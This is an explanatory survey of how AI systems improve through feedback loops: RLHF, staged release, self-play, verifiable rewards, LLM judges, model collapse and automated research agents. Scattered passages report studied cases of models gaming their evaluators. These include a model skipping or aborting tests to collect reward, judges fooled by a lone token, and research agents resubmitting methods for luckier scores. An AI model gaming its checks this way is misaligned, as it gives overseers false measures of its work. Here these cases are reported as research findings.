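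InstructGPT provides little evidence on whether this loop can keep going, because most of the rankings were of answers from the first model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that the scores of a reward model trained on an early model's answers become unreliable as the answers improve, which is a good reason to repeat the cycle. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic repeated it by collecting comparisons on their newest models and training a new model each round. Raters preferred the result, though it also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings.

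*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that shorter rounds bring a bigger improvement, but training new models each time soon becomes expensive. Each round also needs new human judgments, and collecting them is slow, which is one reason laboratories later tried replacing the raters with models.

### Releasing a system to learn about it

Contractors can judge only the answers they see, and a laboratory may not foresee every use of its model. OpenAI came to treat release as a way to learn about uses it had not foreseen. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the model for fake news and impersonation. It released the largest nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports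 that between the two releases OpenAI worked with four outside research groups and watched forums where people might plan misuse. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse but no significant action.

This is decent evidence about amateurs who plan in public but, as Solaiman and colleagues admit, much weaker evidence about governments and skilled criminals. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), added that a staged release may miss some uses, and suggested letting a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported bad results.

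In 2020, OpenAI instead kept GPT-3 on its own computers and had customers send requests to it, so the company could study how they used the model and cut off anyone who misused it. A developer that gives out the model can't do this. Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the model leaked 12 days after the first stage began.

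OpenAI corrected several of its expectations after watching customers use its models for two years. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also had to stop people advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited output length to prevent long misleading articles, but a trial showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI might not have found these mistakes without seeing how customers used the models. But it published no count of the incidents, so outsiders couldn't tell how common they were or how much harm they did before OpenAI noticed.

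OpenAI later made this practice a principle, which it called "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that releases also give society time to adapt. The document presents the release of GPT-2 as an example of the older, overcautious approach. Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one.

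### Testing on the public

Critics object that this method turns the public into part of the experiment. A fault may harm users before the company finds it, and many people affected by a model never chose to use it. OpenAI's record of unexpected misuse supports both sides, because the company learned from each case, but only after it had affected someone.

Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, made a more technical objection in Fortune (2025). He said iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and change little, but OpenAI's next system may differ greatly from its last. The Dota team faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and introduced large changes gradually and reversed them if play got worse. A company can do this with a model on its own computers, but it can't reverse what people have already done with the model.

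The other main objection is that releases speed up competition. In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, to the public. A report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "frantic corner-cutting" that the release appeared to prompt. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The timing makes it likely that ChatGPT hurried Google, but we can't tell from it how long Google would otherwise have waited.

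A company can also learn from use without involving the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment. It does support learning from use, but it also suggests that a company can find serious faults before a public release. Such a trial would reveal less about misuse, though, because staff are unlikely to use the model for things like selling dubious medicines.

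## When can a machine's own signals replace human teaching?

Every new round of InstructGPT's training needed people to read and rank more answers. If a program judges the answers instead, a model can practise millions of times without waiting for people. How well this works depends on what the program can judge reliably. It can apply a game's rules to determine who won, or use an answer key to check whether a final answer is right. Another model can judge answers on almost any subject, but it will be wrong about some of them. A model that trains on its own unchecked output has no evaluator.

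### Backgammon and the help of dice

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It started with random weights and adjusted them using the same kind of prediction error as in the dopamine model, with each game's result as the reward.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that a network given only the number of pieces on each point reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It played as well as his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made measurements. Samuel's checkers program could not invent such measurements for itself, but the new network's weights showed patterns resembling ones an expert might have designed.

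Adding Neurogammon's hand-made measurements to its inputs made TD-Gammon much stronger. In 1991 it lost by 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and a later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. So it reached master level without imitating expert games, though its inputs included some expert knowledge.

TD-Gammon also corrected a mistake that a program trained to imitate the experts of 1990 would have learned. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving one piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured separating the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried this and won, and the old move almost vanished from tournaments.

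Tesauro attributed part of the success to the dice, which lead players into varied positions and help bring even badly played games to an end. He warned that in a game without chance, a program may visit only a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" that gives consistent results when the program plays itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

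Go has no dice, and it is far harder to search than checkers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first tackled it with AlphaGo, a program that learned from expert games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that DeepMind then wanted to do without the experts because, for some problems, human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

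The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its loop:

1. A neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches.
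3. The program counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, which it uses to choose its move.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate closer to the result. The improved network then guides the next search.

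Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The search looks further ahead, finds a strong reply to A, and visits the three moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times. Its probabilities are therefore 25, 70 and 5 percent. With p for the network's probabilities and π for the search's, training tries to reduce this sum:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

A small extra term discourages large weights. If the network put v at 0.2 and then won, the first part is 0.64. The second part is 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. After enough corrections, the network ranks B first before any search, so the next search can use its 1,600 continuations to look beyond B.

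The network can learn from the search because the search plays much better than the network alone. After a longer training run, the network without search had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search, it had a rating of 5,185. To avoid learning from a worse player, DeepMind had each new version of the network play 400 games against the best one so far, and the new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of them.

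AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

People still designed the learner, and their choices strongly affected how well it played. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero's loop could not have made those changes. But the resulting method was not specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar program, AlphaZero, to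 two other games.

### Why an essay has no winner

The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero the legal moves, the exact position after each one and the final score. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the full state of the game.

A program that writes advice for a patient can produce 1,600 drafts, but it can't look ahead to see which one leaves the patient healthier. Unlike a game, the task has no rules that determine when it ends or who wins. Playing against a copy of itself doesn't help, because the two copies can only compare drafts using the criteria for good advice they already have. Tesauro expected this difficulty in 1995, when he pointed out that a program can play any number of simulated games but has only a limited amount of financial market history to learn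 from.

Another advantage of games is that the score is the goal. If AlphaGo Zero had found a strange way to win within the rules, it would still have been playing good Go. In most other tasks, the score stands in for something people want, and a system can score high without achieving it.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming come closest to games, since a program can compare a final answer with a known one, or run a piece of code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a language model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and had it attempt each problem several times. The reward for an attempt depended on how it compared with the others:

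advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts and not in others.

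DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with no human examples of reasoning. Its single-attempt success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps, though nobody had shown it how. But its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read.

The finished model, R1, used more human help. DeepSeek gave it thousands of readable worked examples before the reinforcement learning. Later, DeepSeek added about 600,000 reasoning examples filtered from the output of an earlier version of the model, and about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing. To make the model helpful and harmless, it used reward models trained on preferences. People had also written most of the original training text and the problems, and supplied the answers. The machine's signal replaced human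 demonstrations of how to reason, which are a large part of the teaching, but AlphaGo Zero did without a much larger part.

Researchers disagree about how much such training teaches. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given many. This suggests that training mostly made the models reliable at what they could already do occasionally. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested longer training on a wider range of tasks and found that the trained model could solve some tasks the original never solved, however often it tried. Both results may be right, because the answer seems to depend on the task and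 the length of training.

Tests can also miss failures. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to collect the reward without solving the problem. It could quit before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the system skip them. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, but it can't check whether the formal statement correctly translates the original question.

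### Models that set their own problems

If problems are useful only when the model solves them some of the time, a laboratory will need harder ones as the model improves. Several groups have tried letting the model write them.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model in two roles. As proposer, the model wrote a short program and an input, and a computer ran the program to find the output. As solver, it had to work out the program, input or output from the other two. The proposer's reward was zero for a problem the solver never solved, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore scored 0.75, and one solved every time scored zero. On mathematics and programming tests, the model slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, it had already learned from human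 text, and the computer that ran the programs provided an outside check.

*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), did without that check. Its solver attempted each problem many times, and the program treated the most common answer as correct. Scores on outside tests went up at first. But as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that a stronger model judged correct fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third.

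In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied what keeps such a loop from breaking down. They separated two controls that earlier work had tended to treat together. One is the reward, which may depend on a correct answer or only on the solver's agreement with itself. The other is a gate that filters the proposer's problems before they enter the training data. When they removed the gate, the loop collapsed permanently, whatever reward they used.

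Rewarding a solver for agreeing with itself can favor garbled problems over clear ones. Suppose six of a solver's eight attempts at a clear problem give the same answer, so agreement is 75 percent. If the solver has learned to answer "0" to anything it can't parse, agreement on a garbled problem with no real answer is 100 percent, and the garbled problem gets the higher reward. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, corrupted data received higher rewards than clean data once the solver had settled on a false consensus. They also found that giving the proposer access to true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's reward still depended on self-agreement. Improving one evaluator in a loop can therefore make the outcome worse if another is still unsound.

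A loop may also lose variety. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that proposers converge on a narrow range of problems that satisfy the reward, which leaves the solver less and less to learn.

### Another model's judgment

Most writing, advice and conversation can't be marked against an answer key. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried using a model as the evaluator of whether answers were harmful:

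1. They started with a model trained to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written about 42,000 of these and a model about 140,000.
2. The model criticised its own answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and then rewrote it. It did this several times, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model produced pairs of answers, and another model chose the better one according to a principle.
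4. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Contractors found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, about as helpful, and less likely to avoid questions. So people no longer had to label thousands of unpleasant answers, though they still wrote the principles, judged helpfulness, and checked the final result. With too much training, the model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers, presumably because the reward model gave them high scores.

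*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) went further by making the model judge its own answers. After initial training on human examples, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them out of five, and trained on the best and worst. Between the first version and the third, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, rose from 10 to 20 percent. The model also became slightly better at judging, with its scores matching human rankings on 82 percent of pairs, up from 79 percent.

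That result is encouraging, but it covers only three versions, and GPT-4 was the judge. The average answer also more than doubled in length. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges agreed with people about 80 percent of the time but tended to prefer long answers, answers in certain positions, and their own answers. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect a shared preference for longer answers.

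A model that judges its own answers may also make the same mistake in marking that it made in writing. Chen and colleagues describe one example, in which confident mistakes are rewarded. Judges can also fail at simpler tasks, such as checking whether an answer matches a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models given this task accepted a lone colon, or a phrase introducing a step-by-step solution with no solution after it. The researchers noticed the fault when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings.

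One response is to train the judge as well. In *Self-Trained Verification*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that self-improvement stalls when a judge's scores keep rising but accuracy doesn't. They train the judge to reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

### How training finds an evaluator's faults

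A judge that is right nearly all the time can still ruin a training run, because training doesn't sample answers evenly. It pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, and an answer that fools the judge scores very high.

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 10,000 is a trick with a quality of 0 that always gets the top score. The model produces a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

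| Answers tried | Chance that they include a trick | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Searching harder finds better answers at first, but eventually it finds wrong answers that the evaluator scores highly. A person who checked 100 random answers would almost certainly see nothing wrong with the evaluator, and the score would not reveal the problem because it only goes up as the search continues.

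Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimized against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. Making the smaller models bigger and training them on more data delayed the decline.

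A hand-written reward can also rise while success falls. In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026), AI agents revised the training of simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to push a plug into a socket. Adding a push-through phase raised its best rate of strict success from 0.78 to 1.17 percent. Telling it to push deeper raised the reward again but lowered both measures of success. Jaiswal could see the problem because he measured success separately from the reward.

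Laboratories can stop training early, use a penalty like InstructGPT's, or collect fresh rankings. All three defences depend on access to a better evaluator, even if it is too slow or expensive to use every time.

### Learning with no outside check

NELL's errors built up because it learned from facts it had accepted itself. Language models can have the same problem if they train on text that other models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a new copy on text the first had produced, and kept repeating this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a reply about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the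 original text.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows the cause without involving language. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve whose variance, a measure of its width, is 1. We then fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the one that makes those numbers most probable. The new curve's centre is the average of the numbers, and its variance is their average squared distance from that centre. We then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat the process.

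The fitted centre always lies a little nearer to the 100 numbers, taken together, than the true centre does. The distances therefore come out slightly too small, and on average each generation keeps 99 percent of the variance:

expected variance after 100 generations = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Most runs end up narrower than the average, because a few wide ones pull it up. About half finish with less than 13 percent of the original variance. The centre also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the average variance at 1, but the median run still ends with only about 36 percent of its original variance.

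Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up 1 percent of the data, there is a 37 percent chance that a sample of 100 words doesn't contain it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word will never produce it, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that such experiments throw away the old data every time, which nobody has to do. In the bell-curve example, suppose each generation adds its 100 numbers to a pool that still contains the original 100, and fits the next curve to the whole pool. The second batch makes up half the pool, the third a third, and so on, so a chance error in a later batch has less and less effect. The squared errors then add up like this:

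- replacing the data: 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit
- keeping the data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65

With the pool, the expected variance stays above 98 percent however long the process runs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a simple statistical model. They also found that keeping the data prevented collapse in models of text, images and molecules.

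This is a strong reply to the prediction that AI models will inevitably get worse as their own text fills the web, since the older text still exists. But generated text can still do harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A model whose performance stays steady for a hundred generations has not collapsed by Gerstgrasser's measure, but it may have by Dohmatob's if the same amount of real data would have made it better.

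Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 argument by Hector Zenil that a self-training system degenerates if the share of outside information in its data shrinks towards zero. This can't be true for every way of mixing data. In the pooled example, the original numbers make up only 1 percent of the total after 100 rounds, yet the curve barely changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system needs to be purely closed. They add that nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough.

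Keeping the original data preserves what a model has learned but adds nothing new. The pooled curve never describes the world better than the first 100 numbers allowed. To improve, a model needs something that separates good output from bad. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier could make generated data useful by selecting from it.

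A related result holds when a model revises an answer without any training. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by DeVilling (2025) in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, as the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round raised the amount again.

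### Does improvement follow verification?

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top, followed by running code against tests, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. They claim that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest with the evaluators at the top and weakens down the ranking, though they call this a pattern in the papers they read, not a measured law.

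The evidence on self-play and self-training mostly fits the idea that success depends on a good evaluator. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating every earlier program, R1-Zero made large gains when trained against an answer key, and loops that relied on self-agreement tended to improve for a few rounds and then decay. But a survey can't easily establish that the evaluator was the cause, because tasks with good evaluators also tend to be easy to practice and have clear benchmarks. If a model became much better at career advice, researchers would have trouble proving it, so the improvement might not be counted. The papers Chen and colleagues collected are also very recent, with 74 percent from 2026, and can't include laboratories' unpublished work.

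A better test would keep the model and the problems the same and change only the evaluator. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points. The score rose by 27.1 points when training rewarded the model's most common answer, 24.1 when it deliberately rewarded wrong answers, and 21.4 when it gave rewards at random.

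Chen and colleagues would predict this order, but random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics, still produced almost three-quarters of the gain. Shao and colleagues think the training brought out useful habits that this model already had. Random rewards often did nothing for models from other developers. A higher score after a short run on a single model may therefore be weak evidence of the evaluator's quality.

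A sound evaluator doesn't make the training itself stable. Chen and colleagues report a 2026 study by Jianzhe Lin in which a model was trained to program with a checkable reward. Its performance improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who improved a model's programming by training it on samples of its own code without a verifier. It is not yet clear how far such gains can go.

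The hierarchy also combines several qualities, and a signal can have one without the others. The result of a Go game is completely reliable but shows only who won, and AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because its search turned each game into feedback on every move. A program that checks code for certain kinds of error may never be wrong, but it can't determine whether the code does anything useful. Model judges are less reliable but can evaluate tasks that no formal checker covers.

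The claim works best as an account of how far a loop can go before raising its score no longer serves its real purpose, and the experiments with reward models and self-set problems support it well there. It is much weaker as a prediction of how fast a model will improve, which also depends on what the model has already learned, how much information the evaluator's feedback provides and whether training stays stable.

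## Can machines choose and run the experiments that improve AI?

A sound evaluator can judge any attempt, but a person or a machine still has to decide which attempts to make. Bad choices matter little when a program plays millions of games against itself and each game takes little compute. When each experiment takes a day or costs a thousand dollars, choosing experiments well can save more time or money than evaluating them faster.

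Suppose a developer has 1,024 versions of a training program, arranged from the gentlest to the most aggressive, and wants to find the first one at which training breaks down. Testing them in order takes up to 1,023 tests, and about 512 on average. If the developer tests the middle one first, either result rules out half of the candidates. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds that version in 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

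Errors in the results reduce this saving. If a quarter of the results are wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 6 percent. The developer could repeat each test 21 times and take the majority result, which finds the right version about 94 percent of the time but takes 210 tests, though more efficient schemes need fewer. The saving also depends on the candidates being in order. If they are 1,024 unrelated ideas and only one works, a failed test rules out only the idea tested, and no order of testing is better than any other.

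### A robot that chose its own experiments

In the early 2000s, Ross King's group in Wales built a machine that chose biology experiments. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and biologists can obtain strains that each lack one of them. A strain may stop growing because it can no longer make a substance it needs. If adding a particular chemical restores growth, the chemical is a clue to which step in making that substance the missing gene controlled.

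*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes a program with a logical model of how yeast makes three amino acids. The program used the model to list hypotheses about what each missing gene did. It picked an experiment, a robot mixed the liquids, and an instrument measured the yeast's growth. The program then dropped the hypotheses that didn't fit the results and picked another experiment. Technicians still carried the plates to and from the incubators, but nobody helped to design the experiments or interpret the results.

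The program chose the experiment with the lowest expected total cost, which it estimated roughly like this:

expected cost ≈ C + p × c × J(growth) + (1 − p) × c × J(no growth)

C is the price of the experiment, p is the chance that the yeast grows, and c is the average price of the other experiments. For each result, J is the number of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions needed to identify the right hypothesis among those left. J is 1 for two equally likely hypotheses, 2 for four and 3 for eight. The table shows three possible experiments on eight equally likely hypotheses, with c set at £10.

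| Experiment | Price | How it splits the hypotheses | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | 4 and 4 | £30 |
| B | £7 | 1 and 7 | about £32 |
| C | £100 | 4 and 4 | £120 |

A rule of always buying the cheapest experiment would pick B. The program would pick A, which costs £3 more but tells it more.

King's group tested the machine on eight genes whose functions biologists already knew. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, nine chemicals, used singly or in pairs, gave 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the group limited the machine to five rounds, or about ten days. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the program's choices cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random.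 The program also chose about as well as the best people who tried the task.

The hundredfold saving over random choice overstates what the program gained by choosing informative experiments. The most expensive chemical cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, so a random chooser would often have wasted money on it. Choosing the cheapest experiment first also avoids that mistake, so the threefold saving over that method is the better measure. That was still a good result for a machine whose growth readings were wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly because of contamination.

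A fully automatic successor, Adam, looked for answers that biologists didn't have. By 2009 it had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce 13 yeast enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no previous evidence. King's group confirmed three of Adam's conclusions by hand and described the new knowledge as modest but not trivial. These findings didn't make Adam better at choosing experiments, so the loop had no positive feedback.

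### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

An experiment on AI can improve the system that runs the experiments. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that can run any version of the program and score it.
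2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, and puts it in a prompt with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model suggests edits. AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model for most of the ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program, starting with quick, easy tests to weed out bad versions cheaply.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the new version with its score, and the cycle repeats.

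AlphaEvolve closely resembles Ashby's intelligence amplifier, except that Ashby's generator could be random, whereas AlphaEvolve depends on good guesses. Its predecessor, FunSearch, took millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve takes thousands and improves with stronger models, so an improvement to Gemini can also improve AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, has made small improvements to Google's data centres and to Gemini's own training. The data centres use a scheduling rule to decide which machine gets which job, and a bad rule leaves some machines with idle processors but no free memory. AlphaEvolve tested new rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google adopted the best one, a formula a few lines long, and says it continuously recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel,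 a small program for multiplying large tables of numbers, by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

Those last two figures imply that the rest of training limits how much a faster kernel can help. A 23 percent speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 percent. If that saved 1 percent of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of that time, so even a kernel that finished instantly would have saved no more than that 5 percent.

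Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips, and that in two days the system found a better rule for managing a memory cache, work that had previously taken people months. These are Google's own figures, and its accounts of the time saved on kernel work differ. Novikov and colleagues say this work used to take several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) says weeks.

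Counting only the engineering time AlphaEvolve saves also leaves out some of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which goals would lead the system to valid solutions. An evaluator is easy to write if the goal is a shorter running time, but people often don't know what they should have asked for until they see a wrong answer.

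### Loops that tune training

Other developers have built similar loops for training small models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them in a survey of the field. In autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for a short time, and checks the result against a fixed measure. AIDE2, from the company Weco, changes the tools and instructions that such an agent uses, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the changes that score better. Engelbart would have called this C work, because it improves the process of improvement.

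The main results are self-reported. Karpathy's loop sped up nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot, but METR counts this as anecdotal evidence. Weco reports that its agents outdid human experts at improving the experiment loop. Neither result shows that improvements compound. Weco would need to show that the improved loop finds its next improvement sooner than the old one would have.

The kind of improvement these loops find also matters. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a contest to train an image classifier quickly, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Gains of that kind soon run out. A newer model, Claude Fable, introduced new ideas, so the limit may have come from the two earlier models rather than the method.

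Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test, with 153 runs by 18 models on a similar contest with a small language model. Some runs lasted eight days. The results are still hard to compare with human work because, as METR points out, most benchmarks of this kind include either no human results or only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours.

### Automated alignment researchers

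Anthropic tried a harder kind of improvement, making models behave better without making them less capable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten faults, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Most of the work was on small public models with two to seven billion parameters.

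Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a summary of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

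The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 therefore closes half the gap. The evaluator combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one measure and ignoring the rest. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

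For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence than rising scores on the benchmarks the agents were targeting, and they suggest that the methods changed the models' behaviour.

The comparison with people is weaker. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for addressing one of seven faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. But the researchers got one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents revised their methods repeatedly.

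The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the leader would appear about 5 points better than it was. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

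Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98 percent were variations on one published approach. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not change their scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner infer that agents may not need such guidance, but another possible explanation is that the human ideas added little to the literature the agents had already read.

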